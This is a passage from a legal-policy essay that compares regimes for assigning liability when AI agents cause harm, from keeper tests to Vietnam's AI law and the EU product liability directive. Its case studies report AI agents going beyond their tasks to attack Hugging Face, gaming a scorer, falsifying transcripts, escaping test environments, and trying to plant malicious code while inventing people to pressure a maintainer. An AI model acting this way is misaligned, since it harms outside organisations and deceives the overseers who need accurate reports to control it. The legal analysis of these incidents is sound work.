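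A ban in the terms of use therefore would not protect a developer that counted as the keeper. The developer might still avoid liability because a subscriber who pays for the agent and decides what to do with it may well be the keeper instead. The Russian title test is less helpful to a developer that runs the model itself, because a subscriber who breaks the terms has not clearly taken the model away unlawfully. The Rome Convention's due-care defence for unauthorised use of aircraft is more forgiving.

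The same is true inside a company. If the utility's engineer uses the valve agent to settle a grudge against the plant next door, the utility can hardly call the engineer a thief. It could say that of an outsider who logs in with a stolen password, since nobody entrusted the agent to that person.

Keeping a developer liable for users makes sense while it can monitor them and cut them off, but less sense once a customer has its own copy, because the developer's only protection against misuse may then be a promise in the contract.

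### Deliberate open release

None of the theft defences help a developer that deliberately publishes its weights, because nobody has unlawfully taken the model or used it without the developer's knowledge and consent. The developer's better argument is that it no longer possesses the downloaded copies, because each person who downloads one becomes the possessor of that copy.

A victim in China might argue that the developer has abandoned a highly dangerous object and is therefore liable under Article 1241 for the resulting harm. This reading is strained, because someone who abandons a drum of poison leaves it with no one in charge, whereas an open release offers the model to people who want to use it. But neither the developer nor the person who dumps the drum checks who picks it up.

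Legislators would need to consider liability for theft and for open release together. If developers had to pay for all the harm a stolen model causes but owed nothing after an open release, a developer that guarded its weights and was robbed would be worse off than one that released them to everyone. Some developers might then publish models they would otherwise have protected. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this by also imposing strict liability for the release of frontier models.

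### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, though no outsider had stolen or hijacked them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, produced the fullest independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

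OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But from 8 July, about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Activity fell on 12 July as many of the agents' runs ended.

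OpenAI first said publicly that its agents had broken in on their own to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The difference is interesting for alignment research but hardly affects liability, because on either account no human attacker directed the agents.

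OpenAI chose the models and the tasks, ran the test environment and could stop the runs. The agents chose the target and organised the attack among themselves, with one of them handing out hundreds of assignments. Hugging Face controlled only its own systems. OpenAI therefore had all the power that the keeper test requires, but for several days it did not use it to stop the attack. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

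That last detail comes from the suit California filed on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were leaving the test environment and misusing other people's resources. METR's report gives this some support, since the period OpenAI asked METR to examine began on 26 June and included what METR calls precursor activity. But that does not show that anyone at OpenAI noticed the activity at the time.

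In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when testing models that it knew could be destructive and deceptive, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators details of those incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost.

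OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a poor defence under *Yukon Equipment*, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue. If every lab's agents sometimes break out, a breakout is not extraordinary, just as a seventh break-in was not extraordinary for the companies in Alaska.

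### Why escape is not theft

A theft rule moves liability from the previous possessor to the taker, so it cannot move liability when nobody has taken the thing. The German provision applies when another person uses the vehicle, and the Russian one requires unlawful acts by other persons. An AI agent is not a person under either law, so a developer could not avoid liability by blaming the agent.

Animal law has long dealt with loss of control, because animals can escape on their own. England's Animals Act 1971 has a particularly clear rule. When someone loses possession of an animal, its last keeper remains the keeper until another person becomes one. Someone injured by an escaped bull therefore still has someone to sue, and the court does not need to find that the bull has a new possessor.

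The animal comparison also fits the reason for the liability. A car is dangerous mainly because of how people drive it, so a thief who drives it badly has created much of the danger. A tiger, by contrast, is dangerous partly because it can find a gap in the fence. Similarly, an agent is both useful and hazardous partly because it is good at getting round obstacles. If a developer trains an agent for this skill and then loses control of it, that loss is the risk the developer took on.

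Suppose the valve agent rents a server with the utility's money, copies itself there, and uses that server to damage other firms' systems. Under the English rule for animals, the utility would remain the agent's keeper. A criminal who found the copy and used it would take over as keeper. The hosting provider would not become the keeper just because the copy was on its computers, though it might be negligent if it learned about the copy and left it running.

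The comparison is imperfect because a tiger cannot copy itself. The Hugging Face attack was an escape only in a limited sense, since the agents were still taking part in tests that OpenAI was running. OpenAI could still have stopped them but did not notice that it needed to, which makes it an even clearer possessor.

A company whose agent had always behaved well could still argue that, like the owner of the friendly ram, it had no warning of the danger, but a developer that has lost control of its agents more than 80 times has had that warning.

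### Spending on security

How much a developer spends on security depends partly on which of these rules applies. Suppose theft of a model would cost its developer $200 million in lost business and cause $1 billion of harm to others. The developer can choose standard security for $5 million a year, which leaves a 2 percent yearly chance of theft. Hardened security costs $13 million a year and leaves a 1 percent chance, while near-total isolation costs $25 million and leaves 0.5 percent.

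Assume also that reasonable care requires hardened security. If the developer buys only standard security, victims have a one-in-four chance of winning when they must prove carelessness, and a three-in-four chance when the developer must prove care. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, including security, lost business and damages. All the numbers are invented.

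| Security | Taker alone | Victim proves fault | Developer proves care | Developer regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9 | 14 | 24 | 29 |
| Hardened | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Isolated | 26 | 26 | 26 | 31 |

Hardened security is best for society because it has the lowest total cost once harm to other people is included. If only whoever takes the AI is liable, the developer buys standard security, which is enough to protect its own business. It makes the same choice, by a narrow margin, when victims must prove fault, because they often fail. The developer buys hardened security if it must prove that it was not at fault, or if it is liable regardless of fault.

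The reversed burden of proof looks particularly useful after the Hugging Face attack. METR received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access to study them. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small company suing over a similar attack could not do this. The developer's agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although only on a small scale. A developer that has to prove it took care has a reason to keep records its agents cannot alter, and it would hurt its own case by withholding evidence.

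Holding the developer liable regardless does not depend on what a court can find out, which is its advantage. The developer would have to consider measures that judges seldom examine, such as storing fewer copies of the weights or not training the most dangerous model. In the example, a model that earned $20 million a year before these costs would be worth keeping under the reversed burden, but not if the developer were liable regardless. Giving up the model would be right unless other people benefited greatly from it, in which case Ramakrishnan's objection would apply.

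One proposal is to make developers strictly liable for harm caused specifically by exfiltrated systems, meaning models that leave the developer's computers without permission. Its main advantage is that a victim would not have to show whether a hacker, an employee or the model itself had moved the weights, which could be very hard to establish months later, especially if the model had tampered with the logs. The rule would also give developers a reason to detect thefts quickly, since they would have to pay for any damage the thief did before the theft was discovered.

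But strict liability could also discourage developers from disclosing thefts. A victim can collect from the developer only by showing that the stolen model caused the harm, which is much less likely if the developer keeps quiet about the theft. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet under a fault rule, because announcing a theft invites questions about their security, but strict liability makes the announcement more expensive. Legislators could counter this by requiring developers to report thefts promptly and increasing the damages for those that hide them. Once a victim has shown that a theft occurred, legislators could also have courts presume that the stolen model was the one used, provided that the attack needed abilities no publicly available model had at the time.

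## Joint operation: sharing liability or naming one payer

The developer, fine-tuner and deployer of an AI model can all have power over it at once, whereas a thief replaces the previous possessor. If legislators decide more than one of these firms should answer for the harm, they can let the victim sue any of them for the full amount and leave the firms to settle their shares afterwards. Alternatively, legislators can name one firm in advance to pay and protect the others from the victim's claim.

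The first approach is joint and several liability. The victim cannot collect twice, and whichever party pays has a right to recover some of the money from the others. Fontaine (2009), in a draft for UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law, contrasts this with separate obligations, under which each party owes only its own share.

### Shares and recourse in Russian law

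The *Civil Code of the Russian Federation* covers accidents in which two sources of increased danger interact, such as a collision between two cars. If the collision injures a bystander, Article 1079(3) makes each possessor liable for the full harm, even if neither was careless.

The same rule would suit AI agents that interfere with each other. Suppose a power company's agent briefly cuts power to a pumping station, the water utility's agent opens valves to compensate, and the combined effect wrecks a neighbouring plant's pumps. The plant's owner could claim the whole loss from either company without working out which agent went wrong.

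The possessors themselves get less help, because they have to rely on ordinary fault-based liability when they sue each other. If the plant also ran its pumps with an agent, and that agent contributed to the surge, the plant's owner might lose the strict liability claim and have to prove that the utility was careless.

The original accident involves only one agent, with several firms behind it. Under the relevant provision, Article 1080, people who jointly cause harm are jointly liable. A court can divide the liability into shares only if the victim asks and division is in the victim's interest. It is doubtful that a developer that trained a model two years earlier caused a surge "jointly" with the utility that ran it, so a legislature that wants joint liability in such AI cases should say so.

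Article 1081 governs recourse. A party that has paid the victim can recover from each of the others according to that party's degree of fault, and if nobody can determine the degrees, the shares are equal. (A Russian draft law on AI would make fault matter for the victim's claim too.)

Equal shares are a crude default, but they might be common for AI because it is hard to trace an accident to one stage of training. In the utility's accident, every firm took reasonable care, and it is unclear whether degrees of fault are "impossible to determine" when all of them are zero. If a court decided that they were, a software firm with twenty employees would owe as much as the developer.

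### When one party cannot pay

Suppose instead that the firms were careless. The harm is 100, and a court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the fine-tuner and 10 percent to the deployer. The fine-tuner is a small firm that can pay only 5.

If each firm owes only its own share, the victim collects 60 from the developer, 5 from the fine-tuner and 10 from the deployer, and bears the missing 25. Under joint and several liability, the victim gets the full 100, and the two solvent firms absorb the 25. They can split it in proportion to their fault, 60 to 10. The developer then takes six-sevenths, about 21.4, and bears 81.4 in total. The deployer takes the other seventh, about 3.6, and bears 13.6.

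The outcome can be very different if the recourse rule does not mention insolvency. Article 1081 lets the firm that paid demand from each of the others only the share that matches the other firm's fault. Read literally, this leaves the shortfall with whichever firm the victim sued. If that was the deployer, it pays 100, recovers 60 from the developer and 5 from the fine-tuner, and bears the remaining 35 despite having only a tenth of the fault.

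| Rule | Developer bears | Fine-tuner bears | Deployer bears | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its share | 60 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Joint, shortfall spread by fault | 81.4 | 5 | 13.6 | 100 |
| Joint, victim sues the deployer, which keeps the shortfall | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
| Joint, victim sues the developer, which keeps the shortfall | 85 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Joint, fault unknown, shortfall spread equally | 47.5 | 5 | 47.5 | 100 |

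The best argument for joint liability is that someone has to bear the risk that the fine-tuner can't pay, and the victim, the plant's owner, had no say in who fine-tuned the model. The developer accepted the fine-tuner as a customer and the deployer bought its product, so either could have asked for proof of insurance first.

Developers could respond by refusing small customers, even careful ones, which would leave fine-tuning to a few large firms. Compulsory insurance for fine-tuners would reduce this problem. Open-weight developers have a stronger objection, because joint liability would make them guarantee the debts of fine-tuners they never chose and have no contract with. The rule also does little to improve the fine-tuner's behaviour, since a firm that can pay only 5 has little to lose from causing more harm than that.

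### Hiring someone else to do the dangerous work

Firms sometimes try to avoid liability by paying a contractor to do the dangerous part. American courts have largely rejected this defense in blasting cases. In *Carmel Associates, Inc. v. Turner Construction Co* (1970), Turner was the general contractor for an office building in Manhattan and had hired another company, Slattery, to blast and dig out the foundation. A property owner sued Turner for damage from the blasting, and the trial court dismissed the case.

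Under New York law at the time, a firm was not liable for an independent contractor's negligence unless it interfered with or directed the work, or the work was inherently dangerous, a category that did not include blasting. The *Spano* case, about the garage in Brooklyn, then made blasters strictly liable to their neighbours. The Appellate Division ordered a new trial, concluding that Turner had a non-delegable duty to prevent damage from the blasting. Turner could hire Slattery to do the work but remained liable for the result.

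New York courts protect neighbours in this way, but they do not extend the strict liability to the contractor's own employees.

If the utility pays the software firm to run the agent and deliver steady pressure, the software firm might become the keeper under the German keeper test. Under the rule in *Carmel*, the utility would also be liable, because it commissioned the dangerous work. It could not avoid liability by outsourcing the agent to a firm with no assets.

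This liability extends to customers who commission the activity but not to those who supply what it uses. New Mexico's standard jury instruction on blasting, NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, makes the person who uses explosives liable regardless of care. A note adds that the instruction does not apply to making, storing or transporting them, for which the victim must prove negligence or nuisance. (Alaska is stricter about storage, as the *Yukon Equipment* case showed.) Turner was liable because it wanted the excavation, and on the same reasoning the utility is liable because it wanted an agent to control its valves. The developer is still a supplier, like a dynamite manufacturer, so this liability does not reach it.

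### Joint launches into space

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) covers far more participants. It makes every "launching State" absolutely liable for damage that a space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A country is a launching State if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.

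Suppose one country buys a satellite launch from a second, which launches the rocket from a site in a third, and part of the rocket falls on a power station in a fourth. The fourth country can claim full compensation from any of the other three, and the one that pays can seek reimbursement from the others. The three may agree on shares in advance, but this does not limit what the fourth can claim from any one of them. The Convention sets no default shares for joint launches. If two countries' space objects collide and cause damage to a third country, it divides the burden between the two by fault, or equally if nobody can establish the fault, as Russian law does.

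A similar definition for AI would include parties that most of the possessor tests leave out. The cloud company would qualify because it provides a facility, and the utility because it procures the service. The developer would presumably count as having launched the model by releasing it.

The Convention also differs from the lease rules in that a country's status as a launching State depends on the launch, and no provision ends its liability when it sells the satellite. The same rule for AI would keep a developer liable for every copy it had ever released. That would be much harsher for developers than for countries, because a satellite cannot be copied after launch and countries can usually pay.

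Under the Convention, an international organisation that conducts space activities is jointly liable with its member countries, but the claimant has to ask the organisation for payment first. The claimant can turn to the members only if the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months.

This could work quite well for AI. The plant's owner would claim from the utility, which is local and easy to identify, and could turn to the developer if the utility did not pay. Developers would avoid most small lawsuits from strangers. But they would pay for unsafe models mainly through recourse claims, so the utility would need a right of recourse that the developer could not remove in its standard terms.

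### Nuclear operators

The other approach, channelling, is standard for nuclear power. Under western Europe's main treaty, which dates from 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault, and nobody else is liable to the victims (current version in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, 2024). *Nuclear Liability* (Vasquez Maignan, 2024), an industry workshop presentation, adds that victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss, and that they cannot use ordinary tort law to sue a supplier instead.

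Operators must carry insurance or other financial security. The Convention requires countries to make them liable for at least 700 million euros per accident, and most countries cap the liability. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2017) explains that a second treaty uses public money to compensate for damage beyond what the operator has to pay.

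The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives two main reasons for channelling. Victims do not have to wait while dozens of companies sue each other over who caused the accident. Insurers can also put all their capacity behind one policy, because suppliers do not each need their own cover for the same accident. Vasquez Maignan also presents the system as a balance of interests needed to develop a new source of energy. Suppliers would have been reluctant to sell a pump for a modest price if a fault in it could bankrupt them.

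In the United States, a court can hold a supplier liable, but the operator's insurance also covers the supplier, so the same policy pays. The result is similar to that under the Paris Convention, but lawyers call the American approach economic channelling and the Convention's approach legal channelling.

The two reasons are not equally strong for AI. The plant's owner would certainly benefit from one obvious defendant. The insurance argument matters for the largest catastrophes, which Anthropic itself says might exceed what all insurers together could cover. It matters less for wrecked pumps, which several firms could easily insure at once.

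Liability caps make more sense as help for a young industry than as a way to prevent accidents. If an accident would cause 10 billion euros of harm and the operator's liability is capped at 700 million, the operator bears only 7 percent of it. When an AI developer is deciding whether to release a model that could black out a country, a cap would remove most of the developer's liability for the worst accidents.

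### Oil tankers and their registered owners

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner liable for oil spills. The owner is often a company with one ship and no other assets, while a manager hires the crew and a charterer decides where the ship goes. A German court applying the keeper test might well choose somebody else, but victims can look up the owner in a register. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must also have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly.

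The Convention protects the crew, pilots, managers and charterers from victims' claims, though the owner can still seek recourse against them. It also caps the owner's liability based on the ship's size. For larger spills, victims can claim from an international fund financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The cargo side of the industry therefore pays for part of the damage, even though victims cannot normally sue it.

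Charterers and the others lose their protection if they cause pollution damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it will probably result. The oil company Total lost it over the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999. Total had in effect chartered the ship and had checked for itself whether it was fit to use. In 2012 the Cour de cassation held that Total had been reckless in that check and so could not rely on the charterer's protection.

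A legislature that channelled AI liability to deployers could copy this exception. A developer would then lose its protection if it sold a model for use on water mains after its own tests showed the model sometimes ignored valve limits. The exception would not cover ordinary carelessness, such as skipping those tests.

The named payer would also be harder to find than a licensed nuclear operator or a registered shipowner, because no public register lists who holds each copy of a model.

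### Whether a shielded supplier is still careful

Under the Paris Convention, a company that makes a defective cooling pump for a reactor owes the victims nothing. The operator can recover money from the company only if their contract expressly says so, and from an individual only if that person meant to cause the damage. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* notes that suppliers, transporters, subcontractors and consultants escape liability whatever they contributed to the accident, and asks whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable.

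Nuclear suppliers have other reasons to be careful. Their customers are experts who could lose a reactor worth billions, and regulators check important components. An operator that wants a safer pump can specify one, inspect it and write a recourse clause into the contract.

The water utility can do very little of this. It cannot inspect a model for dangerous tendencies, and as one customer among thousands it will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra safety training that would save its customers $5 million in expected accident costs. The customers would gladly cover the $2 million if they could tell that the model was safer, but if they can't, the developer has little to gain from the training. A law that shields the developer from victims' claims removes its other reason to do the training.

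Channelling all liability to the developer creates the opposite problem, which also arises under the Russian rule on vehicles hired with a crew. Even if the developer can recover money from careless deployers, a careful utility has little reason to ask whether it should use an agent at all. The developer could charge more for controlling valves than for tutoring children, but it would have to find out how each customer was using the agent and which precautions it took.

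Channelling therefore seems to work best when the named payer knows as much about the danger as the suppliers do, or can make them disclose what they know. Reactor operators come fairly close to meeting this condition, but few users of AI agents do.

### Porcaro's hosting provider and user

In the July 2026 Tech Policy Press article that compared advanced AI with dynamite, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School suggests that whoever hosts a model and whoever uses it could each owe the victim full compensation when testing or use does harm. Judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what counted as reasonable care, and he expects the threat of large penalties to lead to better safeguards.

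This pair fits the case that prompted the article, because OpenAI was both running and using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer that serves its model through its own interface is also a host, so it would share liability with the utility under Porcaro's rule.

But Porcaro's rule does not make a firm liable just for being the developer or fine-tuner. If the utility runs a licensed copy on rented computers, only the utility and the cloud company would have to pay. In the example with three careless firms, the two firms with 90 percent of the fault would owe the victim nothing under this rule. The proposal does not shield them from suits for negligence or a defective product, but a victim who has already collected the full amount from a rich cloud company would have no reason to sue them.

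Cloud companies could put some pressure on developers. Unlike a water utility, they are large enough to refuse to host a model unless its developer promises to cover the losses. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a host can still cut off a customer after the developer has lost control.

The drawback of holding cloud hosts liable is that they know little about what their customers' software is for. To manage the risk, a host would have to inspect its customers' work, which many would resent, or charge all of them more, including the careful ones. Customers could avoid both by running the model on their own machines, but each would then be its own host, and the victim would again have only one defendant.

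Adding the developer to Porcaro's pair would fill the main gap, at least for models the developer sells or licenses. The cloud company is a more doubtful choice when it only rents out computers, since it shaped neither the model nor its task.

### A developer's model in an evaluator's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident involving models it controlled jointly with their developers. CTech reports that the developers give AISI access under voluntary agreements. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

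In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

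AISI found no resulting harm, so nobody owes anything. But suppose the maintainer had approved the code and it had wrecked the machines at a factory that used the project.

AISI controlled the conditions of the test. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse), and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it set up the task wrongly, so that the agent treated success within the rules as impossible. It had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. Anthropic had trained the model and given AISI a version without the usual safeguards.

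The factory's lawyers would find the same overlap as in the simulated dry week. None of the attacks could have happened without internet access, but the choice of model mattered too. Agents went beyond the test in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 percent), 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 percent), and none of the 44 runs with other models. The comparison is rough, because a less capable model might not have thought of attacking an open-source project.

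Later research strengthens the case against the developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

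The evidence on AISI's fault is mixed. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he had a reservation about the monitoring. A court could therefore spend years deciding each party's percentage of the fault, which is a good reason to pay the factory first.

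If only the operator were liable, AISI would pay for everything, even if the model's alignment was the larger problem. Porcaro's rule would make the user and the host liable together, so AISI would be liable as the user, and Anthropic would pay only if it had been hosting the model. Under joint and several liability for developer and deployer, the factory could collect from either organisation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents that would be simpler. An evaluation partner had built cybersecurity tests meant to keep Claude offline, but a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If Anthropic had engaged the partner for this work and a court treated such testing as abnormally dangerous, the rule in *Carmel* would make Anthropic liable for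 its partner's mistake. AISI, by contrast, was not working for Anthropic.

Outside testing also benefits the public, so the choice of payer needs care. If AISI had to pay for every accident, it would have a strong reason to monitor its tests, but also a reason to make them less realistic. If developers had to pay, they might stop giving outsiders access, and dangerous behaviour would more often be discovered only after release. AISI and the developers could use their voluntary agreements to divide the cost in advance, as countries can for a joint launch. The developer might take a larger share if the evaluator had followed agreed rules on internet access and monitoring, and a smaller share if it had not. The factory's owner, who never signed the agreement, could still claim the full amount from either party.

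## Rules already written for AI

Few countries, Vietnam among them, have written liability rules specifically for AI, so AISI and the developers would have to settle their shares by agreement. Russia drafted such rules in 2026 and then put the question off. The European Union is about to extend its product liability law to software, and the US Congress has several AI liability bills but has passed none.

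### Vietnam makes the deployer pay

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Law 134/2025, on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 29 covers high-risk systems, which could do significant damage to interests such as life, health or lawful interests. If such a system causes damage even though the firms managed, operated and used it properly, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the provider, the developer or others, but only "if there is an agreement between the parties".

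The water utility would therefore pay for the neighbouring plant's pumps. Its only defences would be that the plant's owner had intentionally caused all the damage, or that force majeure or an emergency had caused the surge. Vietnam's Civil Code allows the same defences for cars, explosives and other "sources of extreme danger".

The law defines a developer broadly enough to include a firm that fine-tunes a model and directly controls its training data or parameters. A provider is a firm that markets a system under its own name, whoever built it. The software firm in the example would be both. It would have safety duties, such as suspending or recalling the system after a serious incident, but it would not have to share the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault.

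Article 29 is closer to the German keeper test than to product liability, because the keeper test also places liability on the firm that puts the agent to work. The legal publisher Conventus Law likens Article 29 to product liability because the party closest to the harm pays first, but that comparison seems wrong, since product liability falls mainly on manufacturers. Conventus Law also notes that developers can still be liable if they were at fault, so Article 29 mainly shifts the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

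For those accidents, the utility depends on its contract. A national power company might persuade a developer to accept a refund clause, but a small water utility that has to accept standard terms probably could not. The law encourages deployers to buy liability insurance but does not require it. If the utility can't pay, the plant's owner has no strict liability claim against anyone else.

Article 29 has a separate rule for hijacked systems. The hijacker must pay, and a deployer or provider whose fault let the hijacker in is jointly liable. This is close to the German approach to stolen cars. The rule does not mention developers. If an outsider takes over the valve agent by planting instructions in an email, even an original developer that did little to train the model to resist such tricks is liable under this rule only if it is also the provider.

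The law helps with evidence by requiring firms, during an official inspection, to hand over the technical files, logs and training data that inspectors need to establish what caused an incident or who was responsible. The authorities must publish their conclusions, and the plant's owner, who has no records, could learn a lot from them.

An earlier draft would have let the plant's owner sue more parties. According to the news site VietNamNet, the version the science minister presented on 21 November 2025 treated damage from high-risk AI as damage from a source of extreme danger. Providers and operators could both have been liable without fault. A parliamentary committee asked for clearer rules on accountability between the parties, particularly for foreign providers. Less than three weeks later, the National Assembly passed a version that makes only the deployer pay. This rule is clearer and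 spares Vietnamese victims from suing a developer in California, but a foreign developer pays nothing for residual accidents unless it has agreed to.

For most systems that were running before the law took effect, firms have until March 2027 to comply. For those in health care, education and finance, they have until September 2027. If the utility's agent has been running since 2025 and wrecks the pumps in January 2027, a court may have to decide whether the utility was using the agent "in accordance with regulations" that it did not yet have to follow.

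### Russia postpones the question

A Russian bill from March 2026 divided the roles differently, into four: developer, operator, service owner and user. According to the law firm KKMP, a company that uses someone else's model through an interface, or adds its own instructions and filters, would be an operator. If it opened the service to outside users, it would also be a service owner. A company that fine-tuned an open model on its own data, changing the weights, might count as a developer.

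Each of them would have been liable in proportion to its fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have had to pay only if they knew, or should have known, that the AI could produce the unlawful result. They could have escaped liability by proving that they had obeyed the law and taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent that result. An operator that had compensated the victim could have sought recourse from the developer.

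The plant's owner would probably have received no compensation for the surge, because nobody foresaw the sequence of valve movements and every firm took reasonable care. The owner's best argument would have been that the utility's measures were not exhaustive, since a simple limit on how fast the valves closed would have prevented the accident. If courts had taken "exhaustive" literally, hardly any defendant could have met the standard. But the owner would first have had to show that the utility should have known of the danger.

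Victims could have gone without full compensation even when firms were careless, because each firm would have owed only its own share and nobody would have covered the share of a firm that couldn't pay.

Sukhanov (2026), a law professor at Moscow State University, criticizes the bill on these points in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization*. Sukhanov argues that AI already fits the Civil Code's category of a source of increased danger. Russia's Supreme Court defines such a source by people's inability to control it fully, and the bill requires regulators to consider the risk that AI will injure people and damage property. The possessor should therefore pay even for accidental harm. If several parties cause the harm together, Article 1080 makes them jointly liable. The bill would have split the claim by fault, though it purported to follow existing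 law.

Sukhanov also rejects making an AI system itself legally responsible. Companies can be liable because they own property they can pay from, but an AI system owns nothing. He suspects that proposals to treat AI as a legal person reflect developers' and users' wish to pass their own liability on to it.

The first part of Sukhanov's argument is persuasive for an agent that controls water valves, but less so for a model that drafts letters. The part about joint liability needs more support, because he would treat developers as possessors only "under certain conditions", which he doesn't specify. A developer that runs the model for the utility could satisfy the Russian title test, but one that only licensed out a copy probably could not. The licensor may not count as a joint cause of the surge either, so Sukhanov's approach might still leave the utility as the only defendant.

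On 23 April 2026, a presidential council on civil legislation concluded that the bill did not deserve support. In June the drafters cut it to 13 articles, and www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reports that they left responsibility for the results of AI to later subordinate acts. They also limited the bill to models with more than a billion parameters. Until there are new rules, the plant's owner can make Sukhanov's argument under the Civil Code, because Article 1079 does not limit sources of increased danger to the examples it lists.

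### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. The new directive expressly includes software, so an AI system is a product and the firm that makes it is a manufacturer. Manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

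The company that owns the plant could not claim under the directive for its wrecked pumps, because only natural persons can claim, and even they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the surge also burst a pipe and injured a worker at the plant, the worker could sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the valve agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, the model. Both could be liable for the full amount. The utility would normally not be liable under the directive, because it only used the product.

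The worker would still have to show that the agent was defective, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if a firm refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

How long a manufacturer is liable for a product depends partly on its "control" over the product. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification or the addition of a component, or if it is able to supply updates, itself or through somebody else. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control.

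The directive's control test differs a lot from the one in the Monsanto case, where the manufacturer lost control by selling the chemical. A developer that licenses a copy to the utility can't stop the valves, but it still has control under the directive if it can supply a safer version. A developer would have to give up updating its models to lose that control, and even then it would remain liable for defects that existed when it released them. The directive's recitals protect a manufacturer that offers a safety update the owner doesn't install.

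A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. Product safety rules decide what counts as substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee;
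- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Downloading a general-purpose model and training it to operate valves without the developer's consent would probably qualify if the developer had never considered such a use. The software firm could still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it had not modified. This defence suits a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can affect behaviour throughout a model, so the firm would find it hard to identify an unmodified part. If the developer authorised the fine-tuning, the modification falls within the developer's control, and the developer can't simply blame the software firm.

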